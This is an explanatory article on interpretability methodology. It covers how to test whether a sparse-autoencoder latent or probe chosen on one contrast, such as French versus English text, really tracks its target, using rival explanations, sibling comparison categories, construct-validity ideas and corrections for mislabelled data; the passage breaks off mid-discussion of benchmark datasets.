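# Testing whether an interpretable feature generalises beyond the contrast used to select it

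## Choosing a feature on a contrast, and what a high score leaves open

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, mostly language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the model's layers then update one after another. These numbers are called the model's activations. Nobody designs them, and a single number rarely means anything to a person. Researchers therefore look for ways of reading the activations that match something recognisable, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review.

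Researchers commonly choose a feature by taking two sets of inputs that differ in the property of interest, called the target, and keeping the feature that best separates them. The two sets are called the selection contrast. This method takes little work and usually finds something, but two sets of texts never differ in only one respect. French and English sentences differ in vocabulary, spelling, accents, word order and, if they come from two encyclopedias, subject matter. A feature that separates them might depend on any of these.

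### Features, latents, directions and probes

A feature is any single number that a researcher reads from the activations and takes to track a property of the input. One recipe starts from a direction. The activations at one point in the network form a vector $h$, often with thousands of entries. A direction is a second vector $w$ in the same space, and the projection of $h$ on $w$ is large when $h$ extends far along $w$. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that learns its direction from labelled examples. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, writes the score of a linear probe as

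$$s(h) = w^\top z(h) + b$$

where $z$ rescales each entry of the activation by its mean and spread in the training data, and $b$ is a constant.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply features without any labels. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation vector $x$, rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, give the two steps as

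$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a(x)W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises both the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the number of nonzero entries in $a(x)$, so the SAE represents each activation with few units, called latents. For latent $j$, the feature is the entry $a_j(x)$, and the direction is the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which the SAE adds to $\hat{x}$ whenever the latent is active.

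A contrast narrows down a list of latents that would be too long to read one by one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. In each layer, the SAE expands 2,048 numbers into 131,072 latents and allows at most 32 of them to be nonzero at a time. Over sixteen layers, that makes about two million latents.

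### Three ways to choose

For latents, the most direct ranking counts how often each one is active. Ferrando and colleagues wanted latents that distinguish entities a model can recall facts about (a famous basketball player, say) from entities it cannot. For every latent $j$ they computed its firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is above zero, in each of the two sets, and took the difference:

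$$f_j^A = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i \in A} \mathbb{1}[a_j(x_i) > 0], \qquad s_j = f_j^A - f_j^B$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the latent is active on input $i$ and 0 otherwise. A separation score $s_j$ of 1 means the latent is active on every input in set $A$ and none in set $B$.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared mean activations instead. With $K$ languages, and $\mu_j^L$ for the mean activation of latent $j$ on language $L$, their score is

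$$\nu_j^L = \mu_j^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L}\mu_j^I$$

With two languages, this score is the difference of their means. It can rank latents very differently from the firing rate. Suppose two latents are both zero on English. The first reaches 20 on a tenth of French sentences and is zero on the rest, so its mean is 2. The second is 1.5 on every French sentence. The first therefore scores higher, even though its firing rate is only 0.1 and the second's is 1. Averaging over many languages also hides overlap. A latent with a mean of 5 on French, 5 on Italian and zero on eight other languages has a French score of $5 - 5/9$, or about 4.4. A latent with the same French mean that responds to no other language scores only slightly higher, at 5.

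The same subtraction works on raw activations, where the mean vector of one set minus the mean vector of the other gives a direction. A trained probe goes a step further. Logistic regression, the standard choice, finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log \sigma(s(h_i)) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(s(h_i)))\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for inputs in set $A$ and 0 for set $B$, the function $\sigma$ squeezes the score into a probability, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Ranking latents means picking from a fixed list. Training a probe builds a new direction out of every difference in the activations that helps to predict the label. If accents help, they go in.

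Researchers often grade the result by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of positives above a threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading. Draw one positive and one negative input at random; the AUROC is the probability that the positive has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

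$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the scores has no effect if every positive-negative pair stays in the same order.

### A latent that fires on French

In an invented example, a researcher runs sentences from a French encyclopedia and an English one through a language model. The researcher counts a latent as firing on a sentence if it is above zero on at least one token, and ranks the latents of one layer by separation score, the difference in firing rates between the two languages. The top latent fires on 92% of the French sentences and 2% of the English ones, so its score is 0.90. If the researcher records only whether the latent fires, the AUROC is 0.95, because the latent fires on only the French sentence in 90.16%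 of random French-English pairs, and the 9.68% of pairs that tie count half. The researcher might be tempted to label this latent "French" without testing it further.

At least three other properties would explain the same score. The latent might respond to Romance languages in general, to any language other than English, or to accented letters, which are common in French and rare in English.

Andrylie and colleagues searched for language-specific latents across fifteen languages. They kept latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and at least 98% of examples in some language, and called a latent specific to one language if its activation probability in every other language stayed below half of the maximum. They found 540 language-specific latents and, by the same method, 503 that several languages share, with particularly high overlap among the Romance languages. A French–English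 contrast would exclude the shared latents that include English, but it would keep a latent common to French, Spanish and Italian, even though that latent isn't specific to French.

A latent labelled "specific" to one language can also be active on others. For example, a latent active on 40% of French tokens and 19% of Italian ones would meet the one-half rule. Among the latents that passed, one "Turkish-specific" latent also responded to verb endings common to Romance languages, and a "Japanese-specific" one was strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. Andrylie and colleagues caution that these interpretations come from the examples that activate a latent most strongly, which can over-represent the unexpected language.

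The usual safeguard is to choose the latent on part of the data and check its score on the rest. This catches latents that score well by luck, as some will on a small sample when there are two million candidates. It doesn't show whether the latent responds to French, to Romance languages or to foreign languages in general, because the held-back sentences come from the same two encyclopedias. Every French sentence fits all three descriptions and no English sentence fits any of them, so the three readings lead to the same prediction for every sentence in the test. A million more sentences would narrow the error bars around 92% and 2% without favouring any of the readings.

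Accented letters are a slightly easier case because they overlap only partly with French. Some French sentences have no accents, and some English sentences contain words like "café" or "Beyoncé". A researcher can examine these sentences separately, but the overall held-out score combines them with the rest.

### Two scores with the same AUROC

Klein gives the cleanest demonstration that accuracy cannot settle what a score measures. Call the target $T$ and let it be 1 or 0. A nuisance $N$, also 1 or 0, is some property distinct from the target that may be correlated with it. In one of Klein's settings the target is how a restaurant reviewer felt about the service, and the nuisance is how the same reviewer felt about the food. Now compare two scores:

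$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the four possible kinds of input come out as follows.

| Target $T$ | Nuisance $N$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under $s_2$, an input with the target scores at least 1 and an input without it scores at most $\alpha < 1$, so every positive scores higher than every negative. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ have an AUROC of 1 on this data and on any held-out data. But if a review is rewritten so that only the opinion of the food changes, $s_2$ changes by $\alpha$ and $s_1$ does not change.

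Klein keeps $\alpha$ below 1 so that the ranking is perfect whatever the mix of inputs. Without that restriction, the AUROC still falls only slightly if target and nuisance usually agree. For example, suppose they agree in 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, and $\alpha = 2$, so that the score weights the nuisance twice as heavily as the target. A negative then outranks a positive only when the negative has the nuisance and the positive doesn't, which happens in $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1%, of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. In the French contrast, "French" and "Romance" always agree, so even a score equal to $N$ alone would have an AUROC of 1.

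The argument is about scores in general, so it also applies to SAE features. Klein measured linear readouts in two language models by editing the nuisance in real texts, but did not test SAE features.

### Three kinds of generalisation

When a researcher reports that a feature generalises, they may mean that it also separates new inputs from the same two sets, such as more French and English encyclopedia sentences. Held-out accuracy measures this, and a high score rules out the possibility that the feature was selected by luck.

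A stronger claim is that the feature generalises to new datasets that share the target. For the French latent, these might be text messages, court judgments, novels or song lyrics in French. If the latent does not fire on them, it was responding to something narrower than French, perhaps the phrasing of encyclopedias. Andrylie and colleagues ran a test that was partly of this kind. They chose their latents on three datasets, then guessed the language of each text in a fourth by counting how many of each language's latents fired. In Llama 3.2 1B, the guesses were only slightly worse than those of fastText, an established language-identification tool. This is encouraging for the latents as a group but weaker evidence about any one of them, because the counts pool all of a language's latents and a single odd one would barely change the result.

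The remaining claim is that the French latent should not fire on categories that resemble French but lack it, such as Italian, German, or English text full of accented names. Such a set serves as a comparison category when a researcher uses it to test a feature. If the latent fires there, the name "French" is too narrow for what it responds to.

A latent can fire on new kinds of French text without staying silent on near-misses such as Italian, and the reverse is also possible. A latent for Romance languages would fire on all kinds of French, but also on Italian. A latent for the stock phrasing of French encyclopedias (thousands of village articles contain "est une commune") would not fire on Italian, but it would also miss French text messages. Either latent could produce the 92% and 2%.

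### Construct, convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists met this problem in personality tests, and their vocabulary fits it well. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of that attribute. They say the question of construct validity arises whenever no outside criterion is good enough to define the attribute by itself. For features, inputs replace people and the target replaces the attribute.

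Cronbach and Meehl's worked example resembles the French one. Test X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, it might measure academic aspiration instead. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that X has negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation, which makes it fairly safe to drop the aspiration reading. They also say that a construct can fail because an untested member of the supposed group does not behave like the rest, or because a non-member behaves as if it belonged. The French latent would fail in the first way if it did not fire on French lyrics, and in the second if it fired on Italian.

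In one of Cronbach and Meehl's cases, a measure built on one contrast also picked out very different groups. Psychologists derived the Pd scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found raised scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and school pupils whose classmates rated them least responsible. Cronbach and Meehl took these findings as support for the scale, because clinicians who knew it would have predicted them. But no description of the original patients also covers the hunters and actors, and Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to try writing one.

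Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish convergent validation, which is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same thing, from discriminant validation, which is the absence of too much agreement with measures of different things. Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, but with the matching subtests of an ordinary mental-alertness test at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47, so they did not measure a separate trait. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies both ideas to language-model benchmarks. Two mathematics benchmarks should agree with each other, and should agree more than either does with a geography quiz.

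Campbell and Fiske also place reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between maximally similar methods, and validity is agreement between maximally different ones. Held-out accuracy on the selection contrast is close to the reliability end, because the held-out sentences come from the same two sources as the sentences used to select the feature.

Testing discriminant validity takes some care when the target and the nuisance are necessarily correlated. Every French sentence is a Romance sentence, so even a perfect French latent will correlate with "Romance" across a mixed collection of text. Klein's version of the requirement avoids this problem, because under it the score only has to be independent of the nuisance once the target is fixed. For the French latent, the nuisance varies only among texts that are not French, so the researcher has to test whether the latent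 fires more on Italian than on German.

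## Listing rival explanations and choosing categories that separate them

To test the French latent, the researcher first lists the properties other than French that could have produced firing rates of 92% and 2%, then looks for texts on which each property and French lead to different predictions. Italian sentences, for example, can separate "French" from "Romance language". A latent that tracks French should fire on about 2% of them, and one that tracks Romance languages on about 92%. Each Italian sentence that activates the latent therefore favours the Romance reading by 0.92 to 0.02, or 46 to 1, and each sentence that fails to activate it favours French by 0.98 to 0.08, or about 12 to 1.

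### Five kinds of rival

The most familiar rival explanation is that the feature responds to a property broader than the target, such as "Romance" or "not English". Testing this requires texts that have the broader property but lack the target. "Romance" is a serious rival because Andrylie and colleagues found overlap among the Romance languages. "Not English" looks weaker. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a forum write-up, reports a search of GPT-2 Small for latents that specialise in one of seven kinds of text, with ten texts of each kind. A latent gained one point for each text in the category that activated it strongly and lost one for each text outside the category that did so. The best latents for the non-English category, which mixed Chinese, Arabic and French, scored only 1 or 2 out of 10. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a follow-up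 on Google's larger Gemma 2 9B, reports that French, German and Spanish texts each activated their own latents. These were small experiments on other models, so German and Polish texts still belong in the test.

A feature can also be narrower than its name suggests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes one cause, called feature absorption. SAE training penalises active latents, so a "math" latent may not activate on a text that already activates a more specific "algebra" latent. In the same way, a French latent could fail to activate on legal French. It would also be inactive on Italian and German, as would a latent for encyclopedia phrasing, so only testing more kinds of French can show that it misses some French text.

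A correlated nuisance, such as accented letters, calls for categories in pairs: texts with the target but not the nuisance (French sentences that happen to have no accents) and texts with the nuisance but not the target (Polish). Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to expect SAEs to produce latents for such cues. They model an activation as

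$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed cue that accompanies the behaviour, such as the word "wait" in step-by-step reasoning. The vector $g$ holds everything that varies from one example to the next, spread at random over $k-1$ other directions with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each. Suppose the SAE has one ideal latent per direction and pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of their absolute values. The best solution then sets every component smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cutoff is 0.1. If $g$ covers 4 directions, its components have a standard deviation of 0.5 and most survive. If it covers 900, the standard deviation is 0.033 and nearly all of them vanish, while the cue survives as long as $a$ exceeds 0.1. Ma and colleagues offer this as motivation, since real SAE training is messier. But it suggests that a letter like "é"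 is a likelier thing for one latent to track than the whole of French grammar.

Some features respond to several unrelated things, such as French and chess notation. A researcher who sees a feature respond to French would have no reason to try chess notation, so the practical test is to check what the feature responds to in a large sample of ordinary text.

A feature may also track the format or source of a text. In GPT-2 Small, the best "math" latent in *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* fired on symbols such as "+" and "=", and the best "Python" latent fired on closing brackets and colons. Word problems without symbols and program code with many symbols would separate arithmetic from its symbols. The follow-up compared the specialised latents for the same content written in different forms, using Jaccard similarity (the number of latents two sets share divided by the number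 in at least one of them). The average similarity between two forms of the same topic was only 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B. It would have been close to 1 if these latents had tracked the topic alone.

### The letter m

A fairly careful comparison can still contain a nuisance variable. In an experiment posted on a forum, an independent researcher found that ten abstract topics, such as censorship and privacy, and ten concrete ones, such as limestone and blood, activated largely different latents in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. But the abstract prompts began "A nuance of the debate over" and the concrete ones "One of the components of", so the researcher tried four more frames that worded both sets alike, such as "Tell me about limestone" and "Tell me about censorship". The Jaccard similarity between the two sets of active latents rose from 0.059 with the original frames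 to between 0.17 and 0.24 with the others, so the original wording had exaggerated the separation but did not fully explain it.

Fifty-seven latents favoured the concrete words in at least four of the five frames. The researcher looked them up on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents and their descriptions. About 70% had descriptions related to the physical world, such as minerals or blood. The rest looked like coincidences. For example, one was described as "the letter m", probably because several of the concrete words, such as "limestone" and "atmosphere", contain an m.

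Changing the frame could not expose this latent, because every frame used the same ten words. The researcher also ran about 280 Wikipedia sentences through the model, and each of the 57 latents was active in at least one. But these sentences contained the same words, and the researcher did not check whether the latents were still more active on the concrete ones. A better test would have used new concrete words without an m, such as "pebble", and new abstract words with an m, such as "morality". The "letter m" reading comes from a catalogue entry, so it needs the same test.

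### A panel for the French latent

The table below shows the firing expected in eight categories under the target explanation and five rivals. "Fires" means a rate near 92%, and "silent" means a rate near 2%. Half of the French sentences without accents come from the encyclopedia and half from novels and forum posts, so this category can also show whether the latent responds to encyclopedia phrasing. The random web text comes from a mostly English collection.

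| Category | French | Romance | Not English | Accented letters | France as a subject | French encyclopedia phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French without accents | fires | fires | fires | silent | on some | on the encyclopedia half |
| Spanish | silent | fires | fires | on most | silent | silent |
| Italian | silent | fires | fires | on some | silent | silent |
| Romanian | silent | fires | fires | on most | silent | silent |
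| German | silent | silent | fires | on some | silent | silent |
| Polish | silent | silent | fires | on most | silent | silent |
| English text about France | silent | silent | silent | on a few | fires | silent |
| Random web text | rarely | rarely | rarely | rarely | rarely | rarely |

No single category separates all the explanations. If the latent fires on Spanish, it may track Romance languages, foreign languages or accents. Testing German and Polish then separates the Romance explanation from the other two, and testing French without accents separates foreign languages from accents. Italian is useful because it is a Romance language with fewer accents than Spanish.

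The results may also match none of the columns. A latent that fires on Spanish and Italian but not on Romanian, a more distant relative of French, may track words or spellings that the western Romance languages share. The researcher would then add that explanation to the list and look for texts that separate it from the others.

### Siblings as hard negatives

Spanish and Italian are siblings of French, or co-hyponyms in linguistics, because all three fall under the same broader concept (their hypernym). Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, use siblings to check the names given to units in image models. In their example, a unit for golden retrievers has been wrongly named after the pembroke, a breed of corgi. If the negatives are pictures of other animals, both the right and wrong names score highly, because the unit doesn't activate on anything that isn't a dog.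 Using pictures of other dog breeds as negatives shows which name is right.

Hoang and colleagues automate the whole check. A language model names a broader category for the concept and five sibling concepts within that category. It then writes pairs of captions, one with the concept and one with a sibling, and an image generator turns them into 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. A unit's score is its AUROC over these pictures, except that ties get no credit instead of half. One unit named "nfl team merchandise" scored 0.984 on a set whose negatives included tennis merchandise. The tie rule matters for SAE latents, which are exactly zero on most inputs. If the researcher records only whether the French latent fires, the rule lowers its score on the original contrast from 0.95 to 0.90.

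For a feature that either fires or doesn't, the AUROC is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(r_+ - r_-)$, where $r_+$ is the firing rate on positives and $r_-$ the rate on negatives. Suppose the French latent actually tracks Romance languages, and 2% of a random web sample is in Romance languages other than French. The latent fires on 92% of that text and 2% of the rest, so $r_-$ is 0.038 and the AUROC is 0.94. A latent for French alone would score 0.95. With Italian as the only negative category, $r_-$ is 0.92 and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The error barely affects the AUROC on the random sample because so little of the sample is text on which the error occurs.

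A system that otherwise works well can still fail on near misses. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns texts into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. For 55% of terms, it placed the correct definition among its top ten candidates. But when it had to distinguish correct definitions from negated versions of them, its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing.

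*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that some common scores barely change when a unit is given the wrong name. In its simplest example, a unit fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Someone who looks only at the images that activate the unit will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because they all show animals. Someone who looks only at the images of dogs will accept "dog", because they all activate the unit. Intersection over union avoids both errors. It divides the number of images that both fit the name and activate the unit by the number that do either, and only "pet" scores 1.

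Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 scores on two tests, one that deletes half of a concept's correct labels and one that adds incorrect labels. Only five scores passed both. AUROC did not, and an example shows why. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 100 pets in a collection of 10,000 images. Deleting half of the "pet" labels, which has the same effect as choosing a name that covers only half the pets, adds the other 50 pets to the 9,900 ordinary negatives. AUROC drops from 1 to 0.997, while intersection over union drops from 1 to 0.5.

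Comparing a category with its siblings does not show whether a name is too broad for the unit. Hoang and colleagues' method named three output units of an image classifier "sharks", although their actual classes were the great white shark, the tiger shark and the hammerhead. In a comparison with stingrays, the name could score highly for all three units. The researcher would have to compare one kind of shark with another, just as testing a French latent requires several kinds of French.

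### Ordinary text from several sources

Siblings cover only the rivals the researcher has thought of. A random sample of ordinary text can turn up others if it is large and someone reads the texts that activate the feature. If an unexpected trigger occurs in one text in a thousand, a sample of 100 texts will probably miss it, while a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including it.

The sample should also come from more than one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found how misleading a single source can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They wanted to know whether individual units in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, had meanings, so they ran a set of sentences through the model and read the ones that activated a given unit most strongly.

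The Quora sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described events, including an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. The top sentences from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggested a clear but different meaning for the unit.

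Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how common this was, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Annotators looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups for units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random draws. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as real units, a shared theme among the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a direction means anything.

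"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the sentence collections, which occupy such different regions of BERT's activation space that a linear classifier could tell them apart. Similar sentences lie close together within each region, so moving far enough in any direction tends to end in a cluster of similar sentences, and the cluster depends on the collection. Annotators also differed a good deal in how readily they found patterns.

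Some directions had the same meaning in all four text collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which grow more common along a direction from any starting point, from dataset-level concepts, which do so only in the region that one collection occupies. They sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. It held in all four collections for only 1.9%, which is still far more than would be expected by chance.

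The study covers only the ordinary units of one old model, and its patterns come from the top ten sentences alone, so its percentages don't carry over to SAE latents, though the advice to test on several datasets still applies. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by drawing prompts from the Pile, a large collection of smaller text datasets, so that each unit's top prompts came from at least two of them. This requirement is modest, since both sources may be formal English prose. For the French latent, web pages, novels and chat messages would be a better mix.

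### Choosing the panel without choosing the answer

A researcher can make the French latent more likely to pass by comparing French with Chinese, Finnish and Python code, or more likely to fail by choosing Occitan, Haitian Creole and English recipes full of French words. To limit this influence, the researcher can write down the rule for choosing categories and the prediction for each before running any of them. The rule should not depend on how this latent behaves. It might select the languages closest to French in a published family tree, a few distant ones and the main subjects of the French texts.

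A language model can propose the siblings, but Hoang and colleagues describe two common mistakes. The first is naming too broad a hypernym. Asked about red sedans, the model tended to answer "cars", when "sedans of a particular color" would have given closer siblings. For French, answering "language" instead of "Romance language" could produce siblings like Chinese and Arabic and make the test too easy. The second mistake is proposing a sibling that overlaps with the concept, such as "rectangles" for "lines". Canadian French would be a bad sibling for French for the same reason, because a latent for French should fire on it too.

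Researchers can also bias a panel by choosing texts according to whether the feature fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common way of testing a written description of a latent, in which a language model reads the description and tries to predict which texts activate the latent. The negatives are texts that do not activate it. Some are random, and others are harder because they activate a latent with a similar direction. This is a good test of whether the description is too broad. But because none of the negatives activates the latent, they cannot show that it fires on something the description leaves out. To test for that, the researcher has to choose texts by their content and then count how many activate the latent.

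Ma and colleagues took latents that separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary text and excluded those that a few inserted words could activate. For each of the 248 remaining latents they analysed, a language model guessed what the latent detected. The model then wrote texts that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and reworded real reasoning to avoid the pattern. A text without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced at least half of the latent's maximum activation on the original reasoning texts. A reworded text counted against it if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it found three counterexamples of each type. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent.

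This is good evidence that none of these latents fires on all reasoning and nothing else. But three counterexamples from a deliberate search don't give an error rate, so it is harder to say how badly the latents fail. Ten rounds might also find three exceptions to a useful latent for French. Running the same search on a latent whose interpretation is already well established would show how much weight to give a failure. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents, since a model might spread reasoning over many of them.

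The researcher should also set some categories aside before choosing the latent. Suppose the top latent fires on Italian, so the researcher rejects it and takes the next one that doesn't. The fact that the new latent doesn't fire on Italian is no longer independent evidence, because the researcher selected for it, so holding back some Italian sentences would not help much. Holding back Romanian and Polish altogether would leave one Romance language and one other language for a fair test.

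### The list of rivals never ends

A finite panel can't rule out every rival explanation, because a critic can always propose another property that fits every result so far but differs from French on some untested text. For example, a latent that behaves like "French" in all eight rows might still fire on Catalan, or on Basque, which is unrelated to French.

This is logically correct, but each category tests many more explanations than the rival that prompted it. If the latent does not activate on Italian, that counts against "Romance", "not English", "descended from Latin" and any other property that all French and Italian sentences share. The explanations that remain after the panel are properties that French has and five other European languages lack. Some of these are reasonable, such as "French or Catalan", but most are contrived.

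Choosing categories at random can also limit how often the prediction is likely to be wrong. Suppose a researcher draws 30 languages at random from a long list, predicts that the latent will be inactive on all of them, and is right every time. If the prediction were wrong for a tenth of the languages on the list, 30 correct predictions in a row would occur only about 4% of the time, so the true share is probably lower. This result applies only to languages on the list, so the latent's behaviour on song lyrics or computer code remains unknown.

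How many rival explanations to test depends on how the latent will be used. Someone removing French pages from an English collection can ignore Catalan if the collection contains almost none, but anyone claiming that the model has a latent for French and nothing else should test Catalan first.

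## Labels and proxies for the comparison categories

To test a latent on a category, a researcher runs a batch of texts through the language model, and some rule decides which texts go into the batch. For the "German" row of the French latent's panel, the rule might select pages from German-language websites, sentences that contain German words, or texts that an annotator or another model called German. Each of these rules is a proxy label, an observable stand-in for the category. If the latent fires on 13% of the "German" texts, it may be responding to German, or the rule may have let other text, such as French, into the batch.

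| Proxy | What it records | How it departs from the category | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | Which collection a text came from | Collections also differ in format, topic and length | Hold out whole datasets; try to predict the dataset from the activations |
| Metadata | A declared language, a web domain, a date | The declaration may cover a whole site, or track something else that changed | Read a random sample, and the texts that activate the feature |
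| Word list | Whether certain words occur | Words have other uses, and the target occurs without them | Test the target without the words, and the words without the target |
| Human annotation | Decisions made under written guidelines | Mistakes, disagreements, arbitrary conventions | Annotate a sample again, including texts where feature and label agree |
| A language model's judgement | One model's answer to one prompt | Error rates change with the prompt and the kind of text | Compare with human labels in every category |
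| Generated text | What a model wrote on request | Typical examples and the habits of the generator | Compare with collected text from the same category |
| The tested model's behaviour | What the model did on one occasion | Lucky guesses, arbitrary cut-offs, difficulty | Repeat with other wordings and cut-offs |

### A German category that is one-tenth French

Suppose the researcher collects German text from Swiss websites whose owners declare German as the site's language. The declaration covers the whole site, and a tenth of the pages are actually in French. Let $q$ be the share of a negative category that has the target, $f_{\mathrm{neg}}$ the firing rate on true negatives and $f_{\mathrm{pos}}$ the rate on true positives. The observed rate is then

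$$f_{\mathrm{obs}} = (1-q)f_{\mathrm{neg}} + q f_{\mathrm{pos}}$$

If the latent fires on 4% of German pages and 92% of French ones, its observed rate on a set that is 90% German and 10% French is $0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.92$, or 12.8%, about three times the true rate for German.

Solving for the true rate gives

$$f_{\mathrm{neg}} = \frac{f_{\mathrm{obs}} - q f_{\mathrm{pos}}}{1-q}$$

which returns 4%, provided the researcher knows $q$. Reading 100 random pages and finding ten in French isn't enough. The 95% interval for $q$ runs from about 4% to 16%, and the corrected rate from 9.5% down to an impossible −2.3%. It works better to read the pages that activate the latent. Out of 1,000 pages there are 128 of these, 92 in French and 36 in German. Dividing 36 by the number of German pages gives 4%, and an error of 60 in that number moves the answer only between 3.8% and 4.3%.

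Both sides of a comparison can contain errors. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes this case as mutual contamination, in which each observed set is a mixture of the two true classes. If $\theta$ is the share of true positives in the set labelled positive, and $\theta'$ their share in the set labelled negative, the difference in firing rates shrinks by a factor of $\theta - \theta'$. The AUROC moves towards chance by the same factor, which is what a relation in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) comes down to for simple ranking errors:

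$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (\theta - \theta')\left(\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac12\right)$$

With a clean French set and the Swiss pages as negatives, the factor is 0.9, so a true AUROC of 0.94 appears as 0.896. Every candidate latent's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough data the best latent still ranks first. Contamination therefore affects the choice of latent less than it affects the rates the researcher reports for it.

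All of this assumes that each class looks the same in both sets, as *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) states. The French pages among the German ones would have to be a fair sample of French, but on Swiss sites they are more likely to be forms, menus and cookie notices. If the latent fires on only 70% of these, the observed rate is 10.6%, and the correction, which still uses 92%, gives a plausible but wrong 1.6% for German instead of 4%. The German pages are unusual too, since Swiss German borrows French words such as "Velo" and "Trottoir", so even a perfectly cleaned batch would not give the latent's rate on German from Berlin.

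Label errors often cluster where a nuisance is strong. In the image classification data examined in *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), about 14% of the validation images contained more than one object, so a single label could not describe them. In classes where a strong misleading cue coincided with a fall in accuracy of more than 20 points, 42% of the images with the strongest cues contained several objects. A correction based on the average error rate would have been far off for these images, which mattered most.

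### When the dataset gives away the answer

The easiest way to fill a category is to take an existing dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of this on probes that label prompts to a language model as malicious or benign. The benchmark pooled 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. Fomin merged one very small dataset into another, which left six entirely malicious datasets, five entirely benign and six mixed. In a single-class dataset, any sign of the source also predicts the label. A probe that detects the format of a collection of office emails can label all of them benign, whatever they contain.

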